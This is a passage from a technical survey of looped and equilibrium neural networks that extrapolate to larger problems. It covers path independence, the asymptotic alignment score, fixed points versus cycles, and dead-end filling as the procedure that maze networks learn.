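The extrapolation failed when Palma and colleagues tested networks on maps from 5×5 to 12×12. The best recurrent network did worse than an ordinary feed-forward one with 12 residual blocks. The recurrent network's win rate dropped as the maps grew, and extra iterations made no difference. Palma and colleagues suggest that lessons from small games may not transfer to large ones as directly as they do in mazes. But the test map had uniform terrain, one unit and one target, so it was much closer to route-finding than to a complex battle. Their other explanation, too little training, seems more plausible because these networks had 1,100 training steps, compared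 with 700,000 for AlphaZero.

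## What is path independence, and does it predict which networks extrapolate?

Recall and progressive loss make extrapolation more likely, but networks of the same design can still perform very differently once they run past their training length. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. They call a network path independent on a problem if its long-run behaviour is the same whatever hidden state it starts from. They hypothesised that, among networks that fit the training problems, the path-independent ones gain more accuracy from extra iterations. Path independence and these gains were correlated across the many networks they trained. Later tests suggest that path independence is useful for checking a finished computation but is a poor predictor of which networks will extrapolate.

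### Two one-line systems

Anil and colleagues illustrate the idea with two rules for updating a single number x. One rule adds 1 at every step, and the other replaces x with (x + 1)/2. These are the first four steps of each, from starting values of 0 and 9:

| Step | x + 1, from 0 | x + 1, from 9 | (x + 1)/2, from 0 | (x + 1)/2, from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
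| 2 | 2 | 11 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 13 | 0.9375 | 1.5 |

Repeating x + 1 keeps the two runs 9 apart, and the value depends on both the start and the number of steps. Repeating (x + 1)/2 halves the gap at each step, so it is below 0.00001 after 20 steps. Both runs approach 1, which is a fixed point because (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

Larger computations divide in the same way. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function reaches the bottom from any starting point, so a harder function of this kind only requires more steps. The result of a weather simulation depends on its starting conditions, and running it longer forecasts a later day instead of improving the forecast for the original day.

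### Equilibrium models and how they are trained

An equilibrium model makes the fixed point part of the network's definition. It reads its answer from a hidden state z* that satisfies

z* = f(x, z*)

where x is the problem and f is the repeated block. The idea is old. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) traces it to networks by Almeida and Pineda in 1987, which received a constant input at every step and ran until they settled. The simplest way to find z* is to iterate the block. Faster methods, such as Anderson acceleration and Broyden's method, treat the equation as a root-finding problem and use information from earlier steps to choose the next state.

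One way to train the network is to trace the gradient back through every iteration. The alternative is to differentiate the fixed-point equation itself, which requires only the final state:

dz*/dw = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂w

Here w stands for the parameters and I for the identity matrix. For example, suppose z and w are single numbers and f = (z + w)/2. The fixed point is z* = w, so increasing w should increase z* by the same amount. Both derivatives of f are ½, and the formula gives (1 − ½)⁻¹ × ½ = 1, as expected.

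Inverting the matrix takes a lot of computation in a real network, so some methods replace the inverse with the identity. In the example this gives ½, which has the right sign but half the correct size. Others, such as phantom gradients, use a rough inverse. Anil and colleagues trained maze networks on 9×9 cells, first with ordinary gradients and then with implicit training. On 25×25 mazes, accuracy was 100% with the full formula and 99.88% with phantom gradients.

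Training a network towards a fixed point does not guarantee that its iterations do much of the computation. In *Solve the Loop*, language models trained this way learned to start close to the fixed point, so further iterations changed little.

A block that is a contraction has exactly one fixed point for each problem. A block is a contraction if every singular value of ∂f/∂z stays below 1 at every state, because the difference between any two states then shrinks at each step. The rule (x + 1)/2 has derivative ½ and meets this condition, while x + 1 has derivative 1 and does not. Anil and colleagues left their blocks unconstrained because they thought it unclear whether the constraint limits what a network can compute. Their blocks could therefore have several fixed points for one problem, or none, and any path independence had to come from training. Bear and colleagues later built contraction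 into their networks.

### Why weight tying and recall are both necessary

Without weight tying, a network has a fixed number of layers, so it has no long-run behaviour to compare.

Without recall, the problem enters the computation only through the starting state. A path-independent network reaches the same final state from every starting state, so without recall it would give the same answer to every problem. Any network without recall that fits its training data must therefore be path dependent. With recall, the starting state can be the same for all problems. Anil and colleagues normally start from all zeros, whereas Bansal's team started from the encoded problem.

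Path independence thus requires the same two components that earlier work had found important for extrapolation. But they are not sufficient, since many networks in the 2022 experiments had both and were still path dependent.

### The asymptotic alignment score

To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues devised the asymptotic alignment score. For two problems x₁ and x₂, it works as follows:

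1. Start both problems from zeros and run the solver to its end, which gives the final states z₁′ and z₂′.
2. Run both problems again, but start x₁ from z₂′ and x₂ from z₁′. This gives z₁″ and z₂″.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of z₁″ and z₁′, and of z₂″ and z₂′.
4. Average the two numbers.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

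A fully path-dependent system can still score well above zero, as two-dimensional versions of the one-line systems show. Suppose the inputs are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1). Under z → (z + x)/2, each run ends at its own x and returns there after the swap, so the score is 1. Under z → z + x, ten steps from zero lead to (10, 0) and (0, 10). After the swap, ten more steps take both runs to (10, 10), which makes an angle of 45 degrees with each earlier result, so the score is 0.71.

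The score can be computed without knowing the correct answers and takes only two runs per problem. It is also a demanding test, because each starting state is a finished solution to a different problem. Bansal's team had similarly switched a running network from one maze to another, but they checked only its answer, not its hidden state. Anil and colleagues considered measuring how sensitive the final state is to small changes in the starting state, but this takes a lot of computation, covers only nearby states, and depends on the scale of the states, which differs between networks.

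### Searching for bad starting states

Swapped states are only a sample of the possible starts. Anil and colleagues therefore used an optimizer to search for starting states that would push the final state as far as possible from the usual one. They placed no limit on how far the start could move. The table shows the results on 13×13 mazes and 64-bit strings:

| Network | Score | Accuracy | Score under attack | Accuracy under attack |
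|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Strings, path dependent | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Strings, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The attack destroyed the accuracy of the low-scoring networks and did not affect the high-scoring ones, so the quick swap test agrees with a much more thorough search. The table is weaker evidence that path independence causes the difference in accuracy, because the path-dependent maze network trained with 8 iterations and ran for 12 in the test, its best setting, while the path-independent one trained with 32 and ran for up to 500.

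The search could also miss a wrong fixed point. It follows the gradient of the final state with respect to the starting state, and near an attracting fixed point this gradient shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. For networks with recall, Labovich proves that small changes to the starting state around such a point do not affect the final state, but the result is local and does not give the size of the region where it holds. The optimizer could therefore have almost no gradient to follow even if a wrong fixed point existed further away. The search began from several different states, which reduces this risk without removing it.

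### The correlation across networks

Anil and colleagues then compared scores with accuracy across many trained networks. For strings, they trained 12 networks with each method, varying training depth (6 or 32 iterations), learning rate, and whether the network used weight normalization, which rescales parameters. The methods differed in solver and type of gradient. They measured each network's score and accuracy on 1,500 strings of 16 to 256 bits, after 512 steps of Anderson acceleration. For mazes, they used 13×13 and 25×25 grids.

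Networks with higher scores were more accurate on both tasks, and on strings this held within each length. The relationship was clearest when the networks ran for a very long time. In general, high-scoring networks improved as they ran longer, while low-scoring ones lost accuracy past their training depth. Smaller experiments on blurred images of digits, matrix inversion and a simple graph task showed the same pattern. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their detailed evidence covers only strings and mazes.

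The relationship also held for single problems. Among the 12 string networks trained with random starting states, answers with high scores were mostly right and those with low scores were mostly wrong. Someone could therefore use the score to check an answer without knowing the correct one.

These results can predict only so much, because the score and the accuracy were measured on the same problems. When the hidden state grows without limit on a long string, the answer is wrong and the score is low. Anil and colleagues found that this divergence caused almost all the low scores on individual strings in their best networks. A low score may therefore be a sign that the computation has already broken down.

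### Changing path independence during training

A correlation could come from some third factor, as Anil and colleagues point out. They therefore retrained the 12 string networks that used plain iteration and ordinary gradients, keeping the other settings and making one of these changes:

- **Random starting states.** Half of the examples in each batch started from zeros, as in testing, and the other half from random noise.
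- **Random depth.** Each training run had a random number of iterations, from 3 to 63 for six of the networks and from 32 to 64 for the others.
- **A penalty on alignment.** Each example ran from three random starts, and the loss increased with the average dot product between the final states, so training pushed them apart.

Random starts and random depth raised both the score and the accuracy, on training-size strings and on longer ones. The penalty lowered both. All the networks stayed close to the same trend line.

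Networks trained with random starts and very few iterations (five according to the main text, six according to the appendix) did poorly even on 32-bit strings when run for that same number of iterations, and their hidden states were far from settling. When they ran much longer, they reached perfect accuracy on 32 bits and nearly perfect accuracy on 64.

This is more surprising given the limited reach of the filters. The block resembles the one in Schwarzschild's networks. If it also has four layers with filters three entries wide, six iterations plus the two outer layers give 26 layers, so during training the last five output bits for a 32-bit string could not depend on the first input bit. The network would then have been trained on answers that it could not compute in six iterations, yet the block still learned a step that produced them when repeated.

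### Cause or symptom?

The interventions make a causal link more plausible, but they changed more than path independence. Random depth also raised the average number of iterations in training to 33 or 48, compared with 6 or 32 for the original networks, and the extra iterations could help by themselves. Varying the stopping point can also help by itself, as it did in the transformers Zhou's team trained.

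The penalty used dot products without dividing by the lengths of the states, so a network could reduce it by making the states very large and pointing them in opposite directions. This growth may ruin the answer for reasons unrelated to the starting point.

Random starts are the cleanest of the three interventions because they leave the depth and the loss unchanged. But they also train the block to recover from bad states, much as progressive loss trains it to improve half-finished ones. That skill may be what lets the network extrapolate, and the high score may be a result of it.

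There is still good reason to expect path independence to help, even though every ordinary test starts from zeros. On a long string, the later positions hold provisional values for many iterations before information from the first bits arrives. The block then has to replace those values, which is much like recovering from a wrong starting state. A network that can't do this will fail on problems that need more iterations than training did. This argument requires recovery only from states that occur in real runs, which is a weaker condition than full path independence.

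Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, saw path independence emerge during training. They trained a small looped transformer to solve systems of eight equations in eight unknowns, modulo 3. At first, the network had many stable fixed points for each problem, most of them wrong, and it settled at the nearest one. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points became unstable, the runs began to converge to the correct solution, and accuracy jumped. When a problem has one right answer, a network can reach it from every starting state only if no wrong answer is stable, so path independence and accuracy had to appear together. The experiment therefore can't show which of them drives the other.

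Path independence alone isn't enough for extrapolation, since a network can reach the same wrong answer from every starting state. The constrained networks of Bear and colleagues are path independent by design, but their travelling-salesperson tours were still much worse than those of a simple rule. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, found a similar limit in the maze network released by Anil and colleagues, which was trained with both random starts and varied depth. It was nearly perfect on smaller mazes, but its accuracy fell above 59×59 cells, the largest size in the original tests. Its results were identical after 1,000 and 3,000 iterations, so more iterations would not have helped. Bansal's network solved every maze up to 99×99 in the same test, although most of its runs never settled on a single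 state.

### Predicting from small problems

For a forecast, the score has to come from problems of training size. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* tests this on three groups of 16 looped transformers, where the networks in each group differ only in their random seed. The tasks are running parity and two versions of a harder task, in which each input is a way of rearranging a few objects and the output is the combined effect so far. All measurements came from sequences of at most 32 items, and the aim was to rank the networks by accuracy at 64 and 128 items. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

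| Measured on short sequences | 24 rearrangements | 60 rearrangements | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic alignment score | +0.31 | −0.66 | +0.21 |
| How much of a 32-item problem the network finishes within its training budget | +0.83 | +0.90 | +0.58 |

With 16 networks, a correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, so the score predicted almost nothing for parity or the 24 rearrangements. The negative result in the middle column counts less against the hypothesis than it seems to, because most networks of that type never learned the task, and the hypothesis only concerns networks that fit their training problems.

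The paper attributes this to the score depending only on where a run ends. Once a network has settled, further iterations change nothing, whether it worked through the sequence item by item or stopped after a few iterations at an answer that happens to be right on short inputs. The comparison used transformers of modest size, and nobody has repeated it on the original convolutional networks. But it is a stricter test than the 2022 correlation, and the score never came first in any group.

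### Random starts in newer puzzle networks

Training networks to be path independent has worked better than using path independence to predict which ones extrapolate. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained a looped network on puzzles from random starting states instead of a fixed one. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 68.6% on mazes and from 84.8% to 86.0% on hard Sudoku puzzles. Adding a little noise at each iteration raised these figures to 82.2% and 86.4%, and the networks also became more path independent. The test puzzles were the same size as the training puzzles, so the gains are on harder puzzles, not larger ones.

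Huang and colleagues no longer require each problem to have a single fixed point. They run the network from many random starts and combine the results, for example by keeping the run that settled best. At a longer running time, using 128 starts instead of one raised Sudoku accuracy from 93.0% to 99.8%. A fully path-independent network would gain nothing from extra starts, because they would all lead to the same answer, so the improvement comes from the path dependence that remained after training.

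*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) shows that the final state can depend on the starting state in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, another looped puzzle network. On one problem, the network had a correct stable state and a misleading one, and it went to whichever was closer to its start. When it started near the correct one, it needed only one or two steps to reach it.

Even if a network reaches the right answer from every starting state, the number of iterations it needs can vary enormously. Lai and colleagues varied the starting state of several looped networks on puzzles such as Sudoku. On hard puzzles, tiny changes to the starting state could multiply the number of iterations needed, because some runs stayed near almost correct answers for a long time. A network that is path independent in the long run can therefore look path dependent, and get the puzzle wrong,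 if it is stopped too early.

The strings, mazes and chess puzzles in the early experiments each have one correct answer, so the network should reach the same answer whatever state it starts from. For problems with several correct answers, *Bifurcation Models* (2026) trains the same kind of repeated block to reach different valid solutions from different starting states.

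## Must the computation settle on a fixed point?

A network can solve problems larger than any in its training without reaching a fixed point. Bansal and colleagues credited their networks' success to settling, but later measurements showed that their maze network usually alternates between two hidden states and still answers correctly. Experiments from 2026 show that training a network to settle helps keep its answers correct when it runs for too long. When the task is a simulation, though, every iteration has to produce something new, so a network that settles has failed.

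### The evidence from 2022

Bansal and colleagues measured how much the hidden state changes per iteration on 13×13 mazes. In networks with recall, the change shrank over the iterations. They took this to mean that the state approaches one that solves the maze and then stays there or nearby. They also made the stronger claim that the networks converge to fixed points and therefore need no rule for when to stop. But the change can shrink at first and then level off above zero, so that the state keeps moving for as long as the network runs.

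Anil and colleagues found such cases in the same year. They ran one maze network both by plain iteration and with Broyden's method, which searches for a fixed point directly. The runs ended in different limit cycles, yet accuracy was 99.98% and 99.97%. The cycles were small. Under plain iteration, the distance between points in a cycle was 0.9% of the state's length on 9×9 mazes, 0.49% on 13×13 and 1.5% on 25×25. Two vectors that differ by 1% of their length have a cosine similarity above 0.9999, so cycles this small barely affect the path-independence score. Runs on bit strings that ended in cycles were also mostly accurate.

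A network can also answer correctly before its state settles. Anil and colleagues trained one equilibrium model with phantom gradients and another with the full gradient formula. On 9×9 mazes, with at most 40 solver steps, one more application of the block would still have changed the first network's state by 11.83 and the second's by 1.4, yet their accuracies were 99.96% and 99.99%.

### A system that never settles and keeps its answer

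A rule for a single number shows how this can happen. Replace x with x² − 1 at every step, and let the output head answer 1 if x is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Starting from 0.5, the run goes as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.50 | −0.75 | −0.44 | −0.81 | −0.35 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Change from the previous step | – | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
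| Answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The state ends up alternating between 0 and −1 forever, but the answer never changes after the first step. The rule has a fixed point at about −0.618, where its slope is −1.24. Each step therefore moves a state close to that point to the other side, about 1.24 times as far away, and the run moves outwards until it reaches the cycle. The system would appear to have settled if we looked only at every second step.

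### Counting pieces and loops

A maze network's hidden state has tens of thousands of numbers, too many to plot its path directly, so Knutson and colleagues used a method from topology, the mathematics of shape. For each maze, they ran the network for 3,400 iterations, discarded roughly the first 3,000, and treated the remaining states as a cloud of points.

The method places a ball around each point and lets the balls grow until neighbouring ones overlap and merge. It then counts the separate pieces and the loops that surround a hole. Some pieces and loops appear only briefly, because of how the points happen to be spaced, so the method counts only those that last over a wide range of ball sizes. The two counts distinguish the possible outcomes:

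| Long-run behaviour | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 1 | 0 |
| Alternating between two points | 2 | 0 |
| Moving around one closed curve | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating between two closed curves | 2 | 2 |

The counts don't record the order of the states, so Knutson and colleagues also looked at the size of the change at each iteration. When a network alternates between two points, this size is constant and equals the distance between them.

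They applied the method to Bansal's maze network, which has recall and was trained with progressive loss, and to the equilibrium model from Anil's team. For Bansal's network, 100 mazes of each size gave these results:

| Maze side | 9 | 19 | 29 | 39 | 49 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two points | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Two closed curves | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
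| Other | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium model settled every time, to within a distance of 0.01, but still got some 69×69 mazes wrong. It lost accuracy on large mazes, while Bansal's network solved them all.

Alternating between two hidden states does no harm here because many hidden states produce the same output, so both states in the cycle can encode the solved maze. The training loss depends only on the output, so training does not push the block towards any one of these states.

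Knutson and colleagues report no correlation between long-run behaviour and accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Bansal's network was always right and the equilibrium model always settled, so neither could show a correlation by itself. The finding therefore rests on comparing two networks that differ in training and in how they run. The equilibrium model used Broyden's method, and this solver may partly explain why it always settled. Still, the comparison shows that a network can be accurate without settling, or settle on a wrong answer.

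### Why a stopping rule may never trigger

Many programs stop iterating once the state changes by less than a chosen tolerance. In a two-point cycle, the change never falls below the distance between the points, so the network runs until it reaches its iteration limit. The extra iterations don't make the answer worse, but they waste computation. Comparing each state with the one two iterations earlier would detect this kind of cycle, though not movement around a closed curve.

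Another solution is to suppress the oscillation. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes a looped transformer that stops when it reaches a fixed point and is modified to limit oscillation around that point. According to *Reasoning on the Simplex*, this model damps each update, but its architecture still doesn't guarantee a fixed point. Damping means moving only part of the way to the state that the block proposes. In the one-number example, moving halfway each time changes the slope at the fixed point from −1.24 to −0.12, and the run comes within 0.001 of −0.618 in four steps.

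Cycles also cause trouble in training, because the gradient formula for equilibrium models assumes that the state satisfies z* = f(x, z*). Neither point of a two-point cycle satisfies this equation.

### Training a network to settle

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* tests whether settling helps when a network runs past its training length. The main experiments keep the input size fixed and increase only the number of rounds of computation that a problem requires:

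- **Sudoku**, with 20% to 50% of cells empty in training and up to 70% in testing.
- **Reachability**, which asks which of 16 points in a network can be reached from a starting point. The longest path has two or three links in training and up to 12 in testing.
- **Addition** of two 32-bit numbers. Difficulty is the longest chain of carries, as when 999 + 1 becomes 1000. It is two or four in training and up to 28 in testing.

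The researchers trained the networks for 16 iterations on 800 examples per difficulty level and tested them for up to 128 iterations. They then measured the average logarithmic rate per iteration at which a tiny disturbance to the hidden state grows or shrinks. They call a network settling if this rate is below −0.05, meaning disturbances shrink by about 5% or more per iteration, drifting if it is above 0.05, and marginal if it is in between.

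To make networks settle, the researchers added a fixed-point objective to the training loss. It penalizes the size of the last change, ‖z_T − z_{T−1}‖, where T is the final training iteration. Adding this objective raised a plain recurrent network's accuracy on additions with chains of eight carries from 12% to 88%. Running the network to 128 iterations could lower its accuracy by 91 percentage points without the objective, but did not lower it with the objective.

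Removing the objective from a design that included it had the opposite effect. Accuracy on harder Sudoku puzzles fell from 34% to 3%, and the network drifted instead of settling. On reachability, accuracy still peaked at 97% but fell by up to 37 points by iteration 128.

The penalty can be too weak or too strong. In the addition network, a weight of 0.005 removed the damage from extra iterations, but accuracy on longer chains stayed low until the weight reached 0.02. On Sudoku, a weight of 1 made the network settle so fast that it solved none of the harder puzzles, though it solved all of its training puzzles. This fits Bear and colleagues' choice to keep their contraction constant close to 1.

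Applying the penalty to the hidden state also matters. When the researchers penalized changes in the answer instead, the Sudoku networks solved none of the harder puzzles. The reachability networks reached a similar peak accuracy, but on at least one difficulty level they lost almost all of it as they kept running.

The broadest comparison covers 164 networks from the project's original experiments, all of which had learned their training task to a minimum standard. None of the 17 settling networks lost more than 0.4 points of accuracy when run for extra iterations, while 30% of the 129 marginal networks and 22% of the 18 drifting ones lost more than 10 points. Settling was thus a very good sign that a network could safely run for longer, but most of the other networks also avoided large losses.

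The paper gives a short proof of why extra iterations can leave the answer unchanged. Suppose the state is about to move by 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.081, with each change 90% of the one before. These changes add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, even if the network iterates forever. If the answer can change only after the state has moved a distance of 2, it will never change. The proof doesn't cover a two-point cycle, because the state's total movement has no such limit. Extra iterations are still just as safe in a cycle if both points give the right answer.

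Settling does much less to extend what a network can compute. A chain of eight carries is longer than any in training but still fits into 16 iterations. When the researchers trained networks with the objective for only eight iterations, average accuracy was 59% on chains of eight, 6% on chains of 16 and 2% on chains of 28. The networks kept what they had learned when they ran longer, but they didn't reliably solve problems that needed more rounds than their training iterations. On Bansal's mazes, by contrast, running for thousands of iterations did solve larger problems.

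The objective also fails in some designs. The researchers built their own version of the network from Huang and colleagues, which includes a similar penalty. It solved only 12% of the harder additions. Without the penalty, it settled by itself and solved practically all of them. Another option is to train with more iterations so that the state has time to settle, but the gains soon level off. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, doubling the training iterations raised Sudoku accuracy from 32.6% to 51.3%, but multiplying them by 16 raised it only to 51.8%. The longest runs needed too much memory for a full gradient, so Huang and colleagues computed it only through the final part of the run.

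Two other results in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* show that settling and correctness don't always go together. A Sudoku network that could not pass information along rows, columns and boxes settled faster than any other variant but solved no puzzles. A plain recurrent network, tested on adding longer numbers than it had trained on, reached its final answers within about five iterations and stayed accurate, although its hidden state never stopped changing. The same kind of network had nearly identical measured dynamics on prefix sums, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 65% with extra iterations. When the hidden state keeps changing, its measured dynamics alone therefore don't show whether more iterations will change the answer.

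### Tasks with no resting state

All of these tasks have a final answer, and a network can stop once it has found it. *LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) studies a task that never ends, using a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that updates by a fixed rule. In Rule 30, each cell holds 0 or 1. Its new value is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. The row 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 becomes 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 and then 0 1 1 0 0 1 0. The pattern is chaotic, so a single wrong cell soon spoils much of the row.

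Kavuncu and Hafez trained looped transformers to advance a 64-cell row by one step per iteration. They trained with 1 to 12 iterations and tested with up to 60, or up to 1,000 for some designs. A network that reached a fixed point would keep outputting the same row, and its output would be wrong almost immediately.

The plain looped transformer learned the training range but became unreliable between iterations 18 and 31, depending on the random seed. At iteration 60 it got no rows right. It computes its next state as x + Δ(x), where Δ is the block's update. Kavuncu and Hafez changed this to 0.9x + Δ(x), so 10% of the old state fades at each iteration. All five networks with this change were reliable up to iteration 60, with 99.6% of rows exactly right on average. Feeding the original row back in at every iteration didn't help the plain network, since the next row depends on the current one,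 not the first.

The fading works because it shrinks small errors in the hidden state until they disappear, while the row keeps changing and different rows remain different. Kavuncu and Hafez describe this as contraction towards the set of valid states instead of towards a single point. A digital circuit does something similar when it restores a slightly weak signal to a clean 0 or 1 before using it.

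They also damaged the hidden state badly enough to produce wrong rows. A wrong row can't turn back into the right one, so the best a network can do is apply Rule 30 correctly to the row it now has. In the six designs with a fading state that worked reliably, 52% to 94% of damaged runs went back to applying the rule correctly, compared with at most 10% in the three designs with a single state and no fading. In a seventh design, which combined fading with a learned gate on the update, only two of the five networks reached iteration 60, so fading is enough for the plain network but not for every architecture.

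Two of the six reliable designs took their rescaling from Fixed-Point Reasoners, where it is meant to help the network settle. Here it kept a moving computation accurate, because training rewarded a new row at every iteration. The disturbance rate used in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* also doesn't distinguish settling from continued movement. The networks that keep 90% of their state have a rate of −0.098, which would count as settling, but their state never stops changing.

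### Needed, useful or wrong

None of these tasks strictly requires a fixed point, but some designs do. An equilibrium model reads its answer from the fixed point, and a network that stops when its state barely changes has to reach one or come very close.

For problems with a final answer, such as Sudoku, addition and mazes, the answer has to stay correct once the network finds it. Settling on a fixed point is the best-tested way to ensure this when the number of iterations needed isn't known in advance, but the maze results show that a cycle of correct states works just as well. Settling can also save computation, as when *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reuses a settled state as the starting point for a related input.

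Settling on a fixed point is wrong when the correct output depends on how many steps have passed, as it does in simulations. It may also be the wrong goal for agents that act repeatedly. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) examined recurrent agents trained on tasks from maze navigation to video games. Once the agents had adapted to a new task, their hidden states followed stable cycles whose shape depended on the task, and returned to the cycle after a disturbance.

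## What procedure do the maze networks learn, and where does it fail?

Dead-end filling is a strong candidate for the procedure that maze networks learn. It blocks off dead ends repeatedly until only the route remains, and the maze network that Bansal's team released behaves almost exactly like it. Dead-end filling solves every maze in the network's training data and also much larger ones, but neither it nor the network can handle loops. The network also fails on some mazes that dead-end filling solves.

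### Dead-end filling by hand

A dead end is an open cell with only one open neighbour, counting only the cells directly above, below, left and right. In each round, the procedure turns every dead end into wall, except for the start and the end of the maze. This can make the adjacent open cell a dead end in the next round. The procedure stops when there are no more dead ends to fill.

Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, print a small maze that takes two rounds. Below, # is a wall, S the start and E the end. Each digit gives the round in which the procedure fills that cell, and dots mark cells that stay open:

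```
#######
#S..21#
###.###
#12...#
#####.#
#E....#
#######
```

In round 1, the cell at the right end of the top corridor and the cell at the left end of the middle corridor each have one open neighbour. Filling them leaves the two cells marked 2 with one open neighbour each. After round 2, every open cell apart from S and E has at least two open neighbours, and the 13 remaining cells are the route.

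Kim and No explain that removing a dead-end cell can't damage the solution, because a route that entered it would have to turn back. In a maze without loops, every side passage eventually ends, so the procedure removes all of them from their tips inwards, leaving only the route.

### The number of rounds

The number of rounds depends on the side passages. Let t(v) be the round in which the procedure fills cell v. A tip has t = 1, and any other cell v in a side passage has

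t(v) = 1 + max t(u)

where u ranges over the neighbours of v that lie further from the route. Suppose a side passage runs for three cells, reaches a junction and splits into one arm of two cells and another of six. The short arm is gone after round 2, but the junction has to wait for the long one and fills in round 7. The three cells leading back to the route fill in rounds 8, 9 and 10.

The total number of rounds is therefore the number of cells from the route to the farthest tip, regardless of the route's length. A maze with only one winding corridor needs no rounds. Larger mazes can need more rounds because they have room for longer side passages. The number of rounds can't exceed the number of open cells, which is 49 in a loop-free 9×9 maze and 20,401 in a 201×201 one.

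Dead-end filling suits a repeated convolutional block because each decision depends only on a cell and its four neighbours. But the five layers of Bansal's block carry information at most five pixels, or two and a half cells, per iteration, so filling a side passage of 100 cells takes at least 40 iterations.

The order of the decisions also matters. In the middle of a long corridor, the route looks the same as a side passage, and only information from the far end can tell them apart. Kim and No tested this on a masked diffusion model, a network that can fill in an answer in any order. When it started with the cells it was most confident about, it solved 93% of mazes whose route had an unbranched stretch of at least 60 cells. When the same network followed the order of dead-end filling, it solved all of them. Dead-end order was about four points worse when the minimum stretch was 20 to 30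 cells, so its advantage is limited to very long corridors.

### Why a loop never fills in

Opening one wall in the small maze, between the middle and bottom corridors, creates a loop:

```
#######
#S..21#
###.###
#12...#
###.#.#
#E....#
#######
```

The shortest route now goes straight down the middle and has nine cells. Dead-end filling removes the same four cells and leaves 14, including five on the longer route.

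Every loop survives because each of its cells has two neighbours in the same loop. A cell can become a dead end only after at least one of those neighbours is gone, so no cell in the loop can be the first to go. Even a loop at the end of a side passage survives, along with the passage leading to it, although no sensible route would go there.

Dead-end filling can't choose between two sides of a loop, because that requires comparing distances, which it never computes. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) trains a small model that solves a maze by lowering an energy, a number that scores each candidate answer. The model learned to fill dead ends on mazes with a single solution, but it solved none of the mazes with loops.

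The paper then adds a hidden layer with one value z per open cell and repeats this update until the values settle:

z_i ← (1/m) · (sum of z over the open neighbours of i, plus 1 if i is the goal)

The values shrink with distance from the goal, so each cell can point towards it. If m were 2.5, for example, the values would halve with every step along a long corridor. The pointers form a tree, which has no loops, and the original filling procedure prunes it down to a path. With this layer and 11 more learned parameters, the model solved 99.9% of the looped test mazes. Dead-end filling is thus one part of a more general method that also uses distance from the goal.

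### Evidence that a trained network does this

Plots of the output after each iteration show how a network of Bansal's design, trained on 9×9 mazes, processes a 33×33 maze over 40 iterations. It first marks obvious dead ends as off the route and the start and end as on it. These marks then spread along the corridors. At a junction, they stop until all but one of the passages have a mark. The network then marks the junction as on the route if one of those passages is, and as off the route otherwise. The textbook procedure only removes cells, whereas this network also seems to extend the route from its two ends. This rule is a hypothesis about the network, since it comes from plots of a single maze.

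*Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, a research plan about networks that solve mazes, reports similar behaviour in a recurrent convolutional network trained on maze images. At each step, the network seems to discard every position with only one remaining neighbour, except for the start and the goal. The network in *NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) has a different recurrent design but also appears to begin at the dead ends.

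In the largest comparison, Knutson and colleagues wrote a dead-end filling program and ran both it and Bansal's network on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The two outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes. The network solved the mazes that the program solved, and where the program failed, the network nearly always gave the same wrong answer.

Any correct solver agrees with dead-end filling on loop-free mazes, so the network's wrong answers on mazes with loops are better evidence of how it works. Each maze with loops allows a huge number of wrong answers, so a network that repeatedly gives the same one as the dead-end-filling program is probably computing something very similar. This result covers only one trained network and only mazes whose start is a dead end. Other networks of the same design may differ. When Esteves and colleagues trained ten of them with progressive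 loss and tested them on mazes much larger than those in training, the average accuracy was 91% with a standard deviation of 27 points.

The equilibrium model from Anil's team often produced the dead-end filling answer with some stretches of corridor missing, especially on mazes that were large or had many loops. Its exact agreement with the dead-end filling program was therefore low, although their outputs look alike. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the model also learned to approximate dead-end filling, but less successfully.

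### Same answers, different steps

Knutson and colleagues use "emulate" to mean that final outputs agree. They distinguish this from a stronger agreement, in which each iteration of the network corresponds to a step of the algorithm. They cite *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, 2023) as giving some evidence that Bansal's network also matches dead-end filling step by step.

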